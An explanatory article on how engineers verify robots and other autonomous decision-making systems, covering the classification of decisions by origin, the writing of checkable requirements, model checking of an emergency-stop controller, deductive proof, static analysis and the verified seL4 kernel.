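# How to verify automatic, trained, adaptive and fully autonomous decision-making systems

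## What verification is and the four places a machine's decision can come from

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Engineers have long verified microchips and aircraft software, which mostly do only what their designers specified. Robots, driverless vehicles and other software-controlled machines now make decisions that human operators, drivers or pilots used to make, often in places their designers never saw. How to verify a decision depends a good deal on what produced it. A programmer may have written it into the code, it may follow from numbers that developers fitted to a collection of examples, feedback from the surroundings may have shaped it, or the machine may have derived it from its own goals and beliefs. Engineers have different things to inspect in each case, so their methods and grounds for confidence also differ.

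### The vocabulary

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (Dennis and Fisher, 2023) defines verification as any process that compares a product with its specification or requirements, and validation as the process of making sure that the product meets real-world needs. For example, a crack detector passes verification but fails validation if it finds every crack wider than a millimetre, as its requirements demand, but hairline cracks cause the leaks on that site. Validation also tends to involve outsiders. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) counts as part of validation whether a system satisfies a regulator's safety standards and how well its users feel that it works.

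A specification is a requirement written precisely enough to check. Many specifications use what Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call the assumption/guarantee style, which lists properties that are assumed to hold and properties the system guarantees in return. For example, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, started from the requirement that their wheeled nuclear-inspection robot keep a safe distance from obstacles, and refined it into the rule that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. This rule depends on the laser scanner detecting the obstacle, so the robot does not break the rule if it keeps moving because the scanner missed one.

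Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a specification. In deductive verification, an engineer describes the system as a logical formula ψ and shows that ψ implies the required property φ. In model checking, a tool automatically examines every possible execution of a model M to establish whether M satisfies φ, written M ⊨ φ. If some execution violates φ, the tool can produce it as a counterexample. Some model checkers explore the executions of the program itself instead of a separate model. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, note that model checking covers every state of a model, but only after somebody has reduced the robot's control algorithms, mechanics and code to a finite number of states. An engineer who relies on a single method therefore has to give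 up some completeness or some detail.

Testing runs the system on chosen cases and compares what happens with what should happen. It examines the real system, but only in those cases. Simulation replaces the surroundings, the machine or both with a computer model, so that a very large number of cases can be run. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) recommends it particularly for systems whose actions could do harm in the real world. A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system against a specification while the system operates. It works under the conditions that arise in use, but it only detects problems. In the paper's example, a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should, but the monitor alone cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future or stop altogether.

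### Sound approximations and statistical estimates

Nobody can examine a realistic machine in every situation and in full detail, so every verification method simplifies the problem. The conclusions an engineer can justifiably draw depend on how the method simplifies it.

A sound approximation is a simplified description that includes everything the system can do, usually along with some things it cannot. If S is the set of the system's real behaviours and A is the set of behaviours in the approximation, soundness means that S ⊆ A. A proof that every behaviour in A satisfies the specification therefore also covers every behaviour in S, including those nobody has thought of.

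A robot halts when its scanner registers a stationary obstacle half a metre ahead. Its speed and the delay before its motors respond both vary, but an engineer can assume upper bounds instead of modelling the variation: the speed never exceeds 1 metre per second, the delay never exceeds 0.1 seconds, and the robot needs at most 0.2 metres to stop once the motors respond. Under these assumptions it travels at most 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 metres, so it always stops short of the obstacle. If the trigger distance were 0.25 metres, the proof would fail, although the real robot may never need more than 0.2 metres in total. Such false alarms, caused by over-generous bounds, waste effort but do not create false confidence. A wrong bound is far worse. On a wet floor the robot may slide for 0.6 metres, in which case S no longer lies inside A, and the arithmetic is still correct but no longer describes the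 robot. Fisher, Collins and colleagues expect such problems because no finite description can capture the real world accurately, and they advise engineers to plan on refining their abstractions.

A statistical estimate is a figure inferred from samples. If a crack detector finds the crack in 970 out of 1,000 test photographs, its estimated detection rate is 97 percent, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 96 to 98 percent. Intervals calculated this way miss the true rate about one time in twenty. The calculation also assumes that the test photographs are a random sample of those the detector will meet in use. A site with different lighting breaks that assumption, but the estimate doesn't reveal this. Testing more photographs narrows the interval but cannot establish that the detector works on every photograph. Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues warn in *An Overview of Verification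 and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (2021) that statistical methods for neural networks may ignore "corner cases", the rare and awkward inputs.

An estimate is sometimes preferable to a proof. The proof applies only to whatever the bounds describe, so an engineer who doubts the bounds may well prefer an estimate based on a sample of the actual detector's results on actual photographs.

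### Three origins, and a fourth

In a series of works from 2018 to Dennis and Fisher's 2023 book, Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their collaborators classify machines by the source of their decisions. An automatic system follows decisions that its developers coded in advance, including any options it has. An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to feedback from its environment, typically through a continuous control loop that engineers describe with differential equations, so its decisions in effect come from the environment. A fully autonomous system decides based on its own goals and beliefs. Its environment influences the choice but doesn't determine it, and an observer may be unable to tell what the reasons were.

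Dennis and Fisher explain the difference between adapting and deciding with a legged robot that walks in a straight line across hard tarmac, smooth ice and soft sand. An adaptive controller takes smaller, slower steps on the ice and lifts the legs higher on the sand. Dennis and Fisher would tend not to call even large changes in gait decision-making, and would call the robot "autonomous" only if it could also leave its line to examine an object of interest. The ground fully explains the changes in gait, whereas the detour makes sense only if the robot has a goal.

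Fisher, Collins and colleagues had earlier suggested another test. If an adaptive system faces the same situation repeatedly, it always makes the same decision, perhaps more efficiently, while an autonomous system could at some point choose differently. This test is weak on its own, because a ticket machine with a counter in its code can also behave differently on the tenth occasion, and nobody would call it autonomous. One usually has to look inside the machine to find out why its behaviour changed, and Dennis and Fisher concede that the line is hard to draw in a definition that does not depend on implementation.

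Leahy and colleagues instead classify a system by its surroundings. They call a factory robot automated, even if it works unaided and intelligently, because strict control over its environment makes all its decisions predictable. Their distinction is a good guide to how hard verification will be, but it is less helpful for choosing a method. Of two equally predictable factory robots, one might run on handwritten rules, which an engineer can read, and the other on a neural network, which an engineer can't.

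A neural network is a program whose output depends on many numerical parameters. When developers fit those parameters to a dataset and then freeze them, the resulting system belongs to none of Dennis and Fisher's three classes, because no programmer wrote its decisions, it gets no corrective feedback after release, and it need not have goals. Its decisions come from a dataset that was complete before release, so trained systems need a fourth class.

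There is a practical reason to separate them. Formal methods traditionally rely on the premise that how engineers design and build a system determines what it does. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance on machine learning for autonomous vehicles, point out that this premise does not hold for machine-learning systems as a whole, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. An engineer could read every line of the training program and still not know whether the network recognises a crack. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in companion guidance of the same title, therefore define verifying a learned model as providing evidence that it will still satisfy its requirements on inputs that were not in its training data.

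Published surveys come close to a four-way division. Farrell and colleagues discuss neural networks separately from general verification techniques. The inspection-robot overview by Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues divides components into controllers, neural networks and symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules). It mentions ordinary code only as the framework that links them, and groups deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, with the other neural networks. Fisher's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls deep reinforcement learning a complex feedback control system.

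If origin is the test, Fisher's placing is the better one, because the learner's lessons come from the environment's responses to its own actions. The placing has consequences for verification. A walking robot's every step alters what it senses next, so errors can build up, while a crack detector's mistake on one photograph has no influence on the next photograph. Fisher warns that with systems of this kind even small errors in a model of the environment can have huge effects. (A controller that stops learning at release lies near the border with trained systems.)

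Where a decision comes from is separate from how much control a person keeps over it. PACT, a scale common in aerospace, measures this control. At level 0 the human does the whole task except its actual operation. At level 2 the system suggests options, at level 4 it acts if the human approves or unless the human objects, and at level 5 it acts by itself. A crack detector with the same parameters could be at level 2 on one site, where it advises an inspector, and at level 5 on another, where it orders repairs directly. A dozen lines of emergency-stop code also act at level 5, but they are still automatic.

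### One robot, four kinds of decision

Many machines combine these origins. One example is a legged robot that inspects an industrial site for damage. Its emergency-stop code halts it when the scanner detects an obstacle within half a metre. A programmer chose both the rule and the distance. Its crack detector, which developers trained on labelled photographs and froze before release, decides whether a dark line on a pipe is a crack. Its walking controller, produced by reinforcement learning, decides where to put each foot. The robot also has an agent above these components, a program that chooses actions from explicitly represented beliefs, goals and plans. The agent decides whether to continue the mission when, for instance, the battery is low and two pipes remain to be inspected.

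Real designs resemble this one. The inspection rover in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) combines a vision system, a battery monitor and an agent that heads for the hottest location on its map unless the rover must recharge. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a nuclear inspection vehicle that must end its mission early if its charge falls below a safe threshold. A decision that only applies a threshold is automatic, whichever component makes it. The agent is useful in situations like one that Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues imagine, in which a robot among barrels of nuclear waste detects liquid moving slowly towards it. The liquid may be a harmful leak or spilled water, and the robot may lack the sensors to tell which. It must decide whether to analyse the spill or move out of the way and carry on, and developers cannot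 encode the answers to all such questions beforehand.

An engineer would verify different parts of the robot with different methods. Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker to prove that their robot's stop function met its safety requirement. They did not prove the navigation software correct, since it relies on probabilistic methods, but the result for the stop function holds even if that software behaves unpredictably. The proof does not cover sensor data processing or the messages between components, so they also tested the complete robot in simulation and in the laboratory.

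Examples from three British research hubs for nuclear, offshore and space robots show a similar split. Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues list model checking only for symbolic agents, mostly automated verification tools and software testing for neural networks, and mostly mathematical analysis for controllers. They offer the list as their own experience, not as an exhaustive review.

A proof about an agent can give a strong guarantee, but only about the agent's decisions. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) aims to show that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe, and states that such guarantees don't cover the external effects of those choices. An agent that has been proved correct can still strand the robot at the far end of the site if the battery gauge is wrong.

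| Origin of the decision | In the inspection robot | Usual method | Strength of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fixed by developers (automatic) | Emergency stop | Formal verification of the code or a model, plus testing | Holds for every execution the proof covers, provided its assumptions hold |
| Data set fixed before release (trained) | Crack detector | Testing on separate data; proofs of narrow properties | A statistical estimate for inputs like the test data; certainty only for the narrow properties proved |
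| Feedback from the environment (adaptive) | Walking controller | Mathematical analysis, simulation and physical testing | As good as the model of the environment, or a statistical estimate from trials |
| The system's own goals and beliefs (fully autonomous) | Agent that continues or ends the mission | Model checking, where goals and plans are explicit | Holds for the agent's choices given its beliefs, but not for their effects in the world |

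## Sorting a system's decisions and stating what each must satisfy

To verify a machine, an engineer first needs a list of its decisions and the origin of each. Design diagrams seldom provide this list, because they show components, and a single component may make several decisions with different origins. The engineer therefore has to sort the decisions one by one, which takes four steps.

### The procedure

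The engineer first lists the system's decisions, meaning every point at which the machine could do more than one thing and the difference matters to somebody. In their overview of inspection robots, Fisher and colleagues observe that ad hoc development often spreads decision-making over many software nodes, and that adding an agent puts the high-level decisions in one place. Without an agent, it is safer to start with each thing the robot could do that would cause harm, then find every piece of software that can bring it about or prevent it. This also uncovers decisions that nobody meant to build. For example, Fisher and colleagues ask whether a robot that detects another person in the building should assume that they work there or that they are an intruder. A robot with no code to distinguish the two in effect treats everyone as staff.

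The next step is to trace each decision to what determined it. It helps to ask what someone would have to change to get a different decision. For the inspection robot's walking controller, that would be the ground the robot practised on or the rewards it received.

Tracing sometimes splits one decision into two. Suppose the crack detector gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the robot reports a crack when the score exceeds 0.7. The score comes from training, but a programmer chose the 0.7 threshold. Lowering it to 0.5 would catch more cracks and raise more false alarms without any retraining.

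The engineer then asks whether the decision can change after release, and who or what can change it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, bases much of its approach to AI on this question. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which developers train beforehand and which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which continues to change in operation. Developers can assure a learned system as part of its design. For a learning system, the FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version, so assurance has to cover the learning itself, which the FAA still regards as a research topic. (It avoided the commoner terms "off-line" and "on-line" learning because readers might think the latter had to do with the Internet.)

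The FAA distinguishes systems by whether they change, not by how they were made, and handwritten rules can change too. Farrell and colleagues describe a domestic robot, the Care-O-bot, whose users can combine existing behaviours into new ones through an interface. These new behaviours are automatic because they consist of explicit rules, but the robot's developers have never seen them. The researchers who verified the robot's decision-making therefore also provided support for verifying behaviours that users enter.

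Last, the engineer records the operating conditions. The car industry calls these the operational design domain, which can include restrictions on geography, time of day and type of road, according to Leahy and colleagues. In a conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), suggests also asking what the system should not be used for. The engineer records the conditions for each decision rather than for the robot as a whole, because darkness can ruin the crack detector's photographs without affecting the laser scanner.

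For the inspection robot, the record might look like this:

| Decision | What fixed it | What can change it after release | Conditions to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for an obstacle within half a metre | Code | A software update | Top speed, floor grip, obstacles the scanner can register |
| Score a dark line as a possible crack | Labelled photographs | Retraining, which produces a new version | Camera, lighting, pipe material and coating |
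| Report a crack if the score exceeds 0.7 | Code | A software update, or an operator if the setting is open | The detector version for which the programmer chose 0.7 |
| Place each foot | Rewards during practice | Nothing, if the developers froze it | Slopes, surfaces, load carried |
| Continue or end the mission | Goals, beliefs and plans | New goals from operators; beliefs change constantly | Accuracy of the battery gauge, events the plans cover |

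### Borderline systems

The walking controller is the hardest entry to classify. It is adaptive in origin because reinforcement learning produced it, but its developers froze it before release, so in use it is a trained system. Under the FAA's definition, it counts as learned. Because the controller no longer changes, evidence about the released version stays relevant. But each step affects what the robot senses next, so checking its footsteps against "right" answers for recorded sensor readings is a poor test. The controller needs to be tested while walking, in simulation or on real ground.

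Aviation bodies have also found that reinforcement learning needs separate treatment. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends its earlier work on machine learning to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The standards organisation EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of the gaps in its main machine-learning standard's coverage of reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

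A route planner that combines handwritten rules with learned estimates of difficulty is a different kind of mixture. Suppose a programmer forbids any route within a metre of a waste barrel, and a neural network estimates from photographs how difficult each stretch of ground is. The planner discards the forbidden routes and picks the one with the lowest estimated difficulty from the rest. An engineer can prove from the code that it never selects a forbidden route, whatever the network has learned, provided that it stops when no permitted route remains. The requirement that it choose the easiest route depends on the network's estimates, so it needs the evidence appropriate to a trained system.

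The proof depends on how the programmer wrote the rule. Some planners add a penalty to undesirable routes instead of forbidding them. Suppose the penalty is 100. A route past the barrel with a learned cost of 20 then has a total of 120, so the planner chooses it over a permitted route with a learned cost of 150. The rule holds only if the learned costs stay within certain bounds, which someone has to establish.

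EASA's 2024 concept paper sorts AI by technique into machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical methods, and calls combinations hybrid. The planner is a hybrid in that scheme, but the label does not show which requirements depend on its learned part.

A long-established function can change class while its purpose stays the same, which gives engineers something quite different to inspect. The FAA notes that older versions of the aircraft collision-avoidance system used algorithms that people designed around scenarios, while the newer ACAS X uses weighted risk models that its developers built with machine learning.

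A model that its developers retrain between versions remains a trained system, even if they retrain it on data from its own use. The FAA subjects each new version to safety assurance, which limits how often developers can release one. The record must give the version number, because a test of version 3 does not verify version 4. If software retrained the crack detector every night and installed the result without anyone checking it, the detector would in effect still be learning.

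Whether a thermostat counts as automated or adaptive depends on the requirement being verified. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) describes it as a controller with two modes, which switches the heater on when the temperature reaches a minimum and off when it reaches a maximum. Sifakis calls it automated but not autonomous, because its controller is explicit, its goals are fixed and its inputs need no interpretation. But it also responds to feedback from the room, as an adaptive system does. An engineer can check from the design alone that the heater switches on at 19°C. To show that the room never falls below 18°C, the engineer also needs a model of the heater, the walls and the weather, which makes this a feedback control problem.

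### Does an autonomous system choose differently next time?

The thermostat is also a problem for Fisher and colleagues' 2018 test, under which only an autonomous system may choose differently when a situation recurs. Suppose the thermostat switches the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C. At 20°C, the heater is on if the room has been warming from 19°C and off if it has been cooling from 21°C. The same reading produces different behaviour because the thermostat stores its current mode.

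The test excludes the thermostat only if internal state counts as part of the situation. Sifakis does list the state of the heater among the thermostat's inputs, and on that reading the thermostat always repeats itself and so fails the test. But an agent's memory, beliefs and goals are then part of its situation too, and an agent with no random element will repeat itself whenever all of these recur. The test would therefore also exclude many systems that it should admit.

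Random choice is another problem. A robot that picks randomly between two equally long routes will eventually choose differently, even though it has no goal that favours either route. Reinforcement-learning systems are often designed to try random actions while they learn. A walking controller that is still learning may also change its gait the third time it meets tiles on which it slipped twice, but it remains adaptive because it learned the change from those slips.

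An engineer could build a better test from the 2018 paper's description of an autonomous system, which may depart from its usual response because it judges its sensors to be inaccurate. The reason for the change distinguishes this case, so the engineer could keep the sensor readings fixed, alter one belief or goal, and see whether the decision changes in the way the alteration would justify. This is easy with an agent whose beliefs are written down, but much harder with a neural network, because nobody has labelled the numbers that might amount to a belief.

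### Writing a requirement that someone can check

Once the decisions are sorted, each needs a requirement. Consider "motor off within two cycles of an obstacle signal", where a cycle is one pass through the control program. Every term refers to something in the machine: a signal, a motor command and a count. An engineer can write it as a formula that must hold at every cycle t:

obstacle(t) ⇒ off(t + 1) ∨ off(t + 2)

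In words, if the signal is present at cycle t, the motor must be off at one of the next two cycles. If a cycle lasts 50 milliseconds, the motor must be off within a tenth of a second of the signal.

A precise requirement can still be wrong. If the signal lasts one cycle and the motor then stops for one cycle, the formula is satisfied, but the robot would barely slow down. The engineer presumably meant the motor to stay off until an operator resets it, and has to specify that too. But the mistake is visible, because anyone can work out which behaviours the formula allows.

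"Recognise a crack" has no such formula. A crack can look like a scratch, a weld seam or the shadow of a cable, and no one can list all the arrangements of pixels that count as one. An engineer can define a crack in the metal, say as a break at least half a millimetre wide, but the detector receives only a photograph. The FAA describes how this disrupts conventional engineering, in which designers derive detailed requirements from general ones and trace each back to its source. A trained network's thousands of weights take the place of the detailed requirements, and nobody can trace them to the general ones.

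An example from Fisher and colleagues' 2018 paper lies between these extremes. A robot's sensor should deliver 20 updates a second. If the rate drops to 10, counting the updates is enough to detect the fault. If the sensor loses its calibration and delivers wrong readings at the correct rate, the robot also needs some description of plausible data to detect the fault.

For the crack detector, the usual substitute is a requirement about a set of examples. For example, the detector might have to find at least 95 percent of cracks wider than half a millimetre, and raise false alarms on at most 2 percent of sound pipes, in photographs that the robot's camera took of dry, painted steel pipes under the site's lighting. Two inspectors mark the cracks, and a third settles disagreements. This requirement can be checked, but it defines a crack as whatever the inspectors marked. Missing a crack that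 they all overlooked therefore doesn't count against the detector, and it may also miss one in twenty of the cracks they did find.

Farrell and colleagues want better specification languages for perception. They mention scene graphs, which describe the objects in an image and the relations between them, and logics for space and probability. Developers could use such languages to state that a system is reliable with some probability on data similar to its training data. This would make the requirement more exact, but people would still have to decide what counts as a crack.

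### From a norm to a condition

Social and legal norms are even less definite. Leahy and colleagues point out that we expect human decision-makers to act "reasonably", but what seems obviously reasonable to a person is very difficult to turn into requirements for a machine. Farrell and colleagues call such norms SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). They give "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate" as an example of a property that is hard to define.

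Suppose the inspection robot shares a corridor with staff. An engineer might begin with the requirement "let people pass" and then define each word in terms that testers can measure. "People" means whatever the person detector reports. "Pass" applies when somebody within 3 metres is walking towards the robot in a corridor less than 2 metres wide. "Let" means that the robot moves to one side within 2 seconds, leaving at least 90 centimetres free, and stays there until the person is a metre past it.

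The new condition leaves out much of the original requirement. Ninety centimetres is enough for a walker but perhaps not for two people with a stretcher. Someone walking up to read the robot's display doesn't want it to move aside, and in an evacuation it should not be standing in the corridor at all. The condition also omits "culturally appropriate" entirely. It relies on the person detector, so defining a person now raises the same problem as defining a crack did. Leahy and colleagues make a similar point about the rule that a vehicle must stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. The rule involves how the vehicle perceives the pedestrian, what it decides and how it carries out the decision, each described in different terms.

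Real projects make the same trade. Farrell and colleagues describe a factory robot that hands table legs to a human partner. The requirement to hand over a leg when the person is ready became a check of the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure, though a distracted person could presumably pass all three checks. The FAA discusses a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others. It treats this as a safety matter and requires the designer to show that the system works across the whole community of pilots. An engineer can check that by measuring performance in each group, but may miss groups that nobody thought to measure. Whether anyone should monitor pilots in this way is a social question, and the FAA treats such questions as outside its authority.

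Legal and safety targets are often numerical from the start, but they too must be refined into requirements for each component. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Checking this directly would mean running unverified vehicles on public roads for a long time, so engineers of conventional systems work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must be for the vehicle to meet the target. If they leave out a cause of accidents, the vehicle can miss the target even when every component meets its requirements. Leahy and colleagues therefore call for research on verifying the refinement itself.

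The original norm is therefore worth keeping next to the condition that replaced it, with a list of known cases where the two differ. People who use the corridor can then say whether the losses are acceptable.

### Rating a system on ten characteristics

Requirements and origins narrow the choice of method, but two systems with the same kinds of decision may still need different treatment. A subgroup of contributors to Farrell and colleagues' 2026 workshop report proposes comparing systems by rating each from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics. Openness is how far the environment lies outside anyone's control, and uncertainty is how unsure engineers are about that environment. Change covers how often and how much the environment, the requirements and the implementation will shift. Risk is the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability. Software, hardware and perception each receive a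 rating for complexity. The remaining characteristics are how strict regulation is, how much control people can exert, and how quickly a person would have to take over if asked.

The group applied the scheme to the workshop's case studies, which all scored 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change. Scores for take-over time and regulation each ranged from 1 to 5. The group also rated how much each system needs properties such as safety, security, fairness and compliance with SLEEC norms. Fully autonomous cars needed all of them to a high degree, while a firefighting drone and a factory robot, which have constrained environments and limited actions, needed much less.

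The group draws each set of ratings as a radar plot, with one axis for each characteristic. An engineer would choose a verification technique by comparing the system's plot with one showing how well the technique handles each characteristic. The group suggests, for instance, that runtime monitoring suits a high-risk system because it can suppress dangerous manoeuvres. But this comparison requires ratings for the techniques as well, and the group's two plots show only systems.

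The contributors call the ratings their own "subjective assessment" and describe them as an illustration. They also note that the numbers are discrete ratings, not a numerical scale, so a 4 is not twice a 2 and the area of a plot has no exact meaning. Rating risk by multiplying severity by probability can also give a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance the same score. A characteristic on which every system scores about the same, as with risk here, does little to distinguish them. The scheme is more useful as a list of questions than as a calculation, and it works better for single decisions than for a whole robot. The inspection robot's emergency stop and crack detector, for example, share a site and a regulator but differ greatly in the complexity of their perception.

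### What goes wrong when a decision lands in the wrong class

If engineers treat a trained system as an automatic one, they may rely on tests that show almost nothing about whether its decisions are correct. A common measure of software testing is the share of program lines that the tests have run. A simple neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every photograph, so a single photograph can run every line and produce a score of 100 percent, even if the network misses cracks in other photographs.

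Verifiers who treat the frozen walking controller as an ordinary trained system may check its footsteps one at a time against recorded data and miss the small errors that add up to a fall. Mistaking a system that is still learning for one that has finished is worse, because the tested version may no longer exist.

Errors in the other direction mostly make verification more expensive. A team that classes the whole robot as "AI" because it contains a neural network may rely on testing for everything, and miss a proof about the emergency stop that it could readily have produced. Calling a fixed threshold the robot's own choice can also obscure who is responsible for it. The FAA warns against describing AI as if it were a person because, when automation takes over a task, responsibility moves from the human operator to the system's designer, not to the machine.

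If engineers mistake an agent for automatic code, it may pass every scenario on their list and later face a combination of goals and beliefs that they didn't list. For example, they may have tested how a robot responds to a low battery and to a possible leak, but not what it does when both occur at once.

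## Proving that fixed code meets its requirements

The inspection robot's emergency stop is a good candidate for proof because it makes few decisions and a programmer fixed each one in advance. Engineers can prove properties of such code by model checking, deductive proof or static analysis. The three methods need different inputs, and a failure means something different in each.

### Model checking the emergency stop

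A model checker takes a specification and a model, which describes the states a system can be in and the steps between them. Suppose the stop function has four modes: Ready, Walking, Braking and Halted. It reads three yes-or-no sensors: *obstacle* (the scanner registers something within half a metre), *still* (the robot is not moving) and *button* (an operator is pressing the start button). Each mode can occur with any of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sensor combinations, so the model has 32 states. On every cycle the program reads the sensors and picks the next mode:

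| Current mode | Next mode |
|---|---|
| Ready | Walking if *button* and not *obstacle*; otherwise Ready |
| Walking | Braking if *obstacle*; otherwise Walking |
| Braking | Halted if *still*; otherwise Braking |
| Halted | Walking if *button*; otherwise Halted |

The robot starts in Ready. The model contains no description of the site, so the sensors may take any values at any time.

Engineers usually write the specification in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always p", written G p, means that p holds now and at every later cycle. "Eventually p", written F p, means that p holds now or at some later cycle. "Next p", written X p, refers to the following cycle. The requirement here is that the robot must never be walking one cycle after an obstacle signal:

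G (obstacle ⇒ X ¬walking)

The model checker begins with the eight Ready states and follows every possible step, keeping a record of the states it has visited. With this program it finds a violation and returns this counterexample:

| Cycle | Mode | *obstacle* | *still* | *button* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ready | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | Walking | yes | no | no |
| 2 | Braking | yes | yes | no |
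| 3 | Halted | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | Walking | yes | no | no |

The programmer remembered to check for an obstacle before the first start but not before a restart, so an operator who presses the button too early sends the robot into the obstacle it stopped for. The programmer fixes this by giving Halted the same condition as Ready, which is to change to Walking if *button* and not *obstacle*. The checker now visits all 32 states without finding a violation. This result covers runs of any length, since even a run of a million cycles only passes through those 32 states.

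Requirements with "eventually" fail in another way. The formula G (braking ⇒ F halted) requires every braking manoeuvre to end in a halt. Even the repaired program violates it, and the counterexample is a loop in which the robot stays in Braking because *still* never becomes true. The model allows this because it contains no physics. The check succeeds if the engineer adds the assumption G (braking ⇒ F still), which means that a braking robot eventually comes to rest and the sensor registers it. A broken motion sensor would make this assumption false, and the robot might then never reach Halted.

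### When the states multiply

Adding ten more yes-or-no variables, such as whether the lights are on or the arm is folded, multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which gives 32,768. A computer can still check them all quickly. But each further variable doubles the number, and another thirty would bring it to about 35 trillion. Engineers call this state explosion, and it is the main practical obstacle to model checking.

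One remedy is abstraction. If the stop function doesn't depend on the lights, even indirectly, the engineer can delete the variable for the lights without affecting the result. If none of the ten variables matters, deleting them all shrinks the model back to 32 states.

The engineer can also delete a variable that does matter, provided that the model then allows everything the program could have done with either value. The model is then a sound approximation, so any requirement it meets is also met by the program, but a counterexample may be spurious. Suppose that in Halted mode the repaired program uses a variable called *blocked*, which it copies from the scanner on every cycle, instead of reading the scanner directly. Without *blocked*, the model has to allow a restart in front of an obstacle, and the checker reports a violation that the real program cannot produce. The engineer or the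 tool then restores only that variable and tries again with 64 states instead of 32,768.

Symbolic methods keep all the variables but handle states in sets, which they describe with formulas. In the faulty program, the requirement fails at the next step from exactly those states that satisfy

halted ∧ obstacle ∧ button

This formula describes 2 of the 32 states in the small model and 2,048 of the 32,768 in the large one. It is equally short for both. The checker works backwards from it, computing a formula for the states that can lead there in one step, then in two, until it reaches a starting state or finds no new states. In the repaired program, the robot leaves Halted only when there is no obstacle, so no state satisfies the corresponding formula and the search ends immediately. For some systems, though, the formulas grow too large.

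Another symbolic method uses a solver to search for a run of at most k steps that violates the requirement. It finds the fault above with k = 4 but not with k = 3, so a search that finds nothing proves only that there is no counterexample of k steps or fewer.

### Deductive proof and static analysis

The *obstacle* signal itself comes from code. Suppose the scanner delivers 360 distances per sweep, each stored as a 16-bit number. There are 2⁵⁷⁶⁰ possible sweeps, far too many to check one by one. The program sets *found* to false, goes through the distances in order, and sets *found* to true whenever one is below 50 centimetres.

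For a deductive proof, the engineer supplies the code, its specification and usually some intermediate claims. Here the specification is that *found* ends up true exactly when at least one distance is below 50. The intermediate claim, a loop invariant, is that after i readings *found* is true exactly when one of the first i distances is below 50. A tool turns these into three smaller statements to prove:

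1. The invariant holds at the start, when i = 0 and *found* is false.
2. If it holds after i readings, it holds after i + 1.
3. If it holds after the last reading, the specification is met.

All three are true for any number of distances, whatever their values. If the programmer had mistakenly started with the second distance, the proof would fail, and a solver could produce a sweep whose first distance is 30 as a counterexample. A proof can also fail when the code is correct, because the invariant is too weak or the solver runs out of time.

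Verifiers such as Dafny generate these statements and pass them to an automatic solver. Farrell and colleagues' workshop report describes a project that used Dafny on software for a robotic arm that captures space debris. Experiments on a physical testbed later exposed hardware limits that had not shown up in simulation. For harder theorems, engineers use a proof assistant. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) describes this as a tool that takes a theorem and its proof and checks whether the proof is correct. Traditionally a person has had to write the proof, which makes the method expensive.

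Static analysis requires less work from the engineer because the tool needs only the source code. Without running the code, it works out what values each variable could have at each point. It typically looks for standard errors, such as division by zero, and returns a list of warnings. If the analysis is sound, an empty list proves that the errors it covers cannot occur. However, a sound analysis can also produce false alarms. Suppose a program copies the same speed, between 0 and 100, into *left* and *right*, then divides by *left* − *right* + 1. The divisor is always 1, but an analyser that tracks only the range of each variable calculates that it lies between −99 and 101 and warns about a possible zero. Many popular analysers aren't sound and merely search for suspicious patterns, so an empty list from one of them doesn't prove that the code is free of those errors.

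No tool can settle every question about every program. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program eventually stops on a given input. A programmer could use it to write a program D, which reads the text of any program, finds out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A verification tool must therefore restrict the programs it accepts, rely on human help, raise false alarms, miss errors or sometimes fail to finish. This doesn't affect the 32-state emergency stop, because the properties of a finite model can always be decided in principle, although a large model may have too many states to check in practice.

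### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

The best-known proof about a large piece of fixed code concerns seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein (2009) and twelve colleagues described seL4 at three levels. The abstract specification defines what each operation does. For scheduling, it allows the kernel to run any task that is ready. The executable specification defines how the kernel chooses that task, which is by searching queues in order of priority. The C code implements the same search with pointers and tightly packed data.

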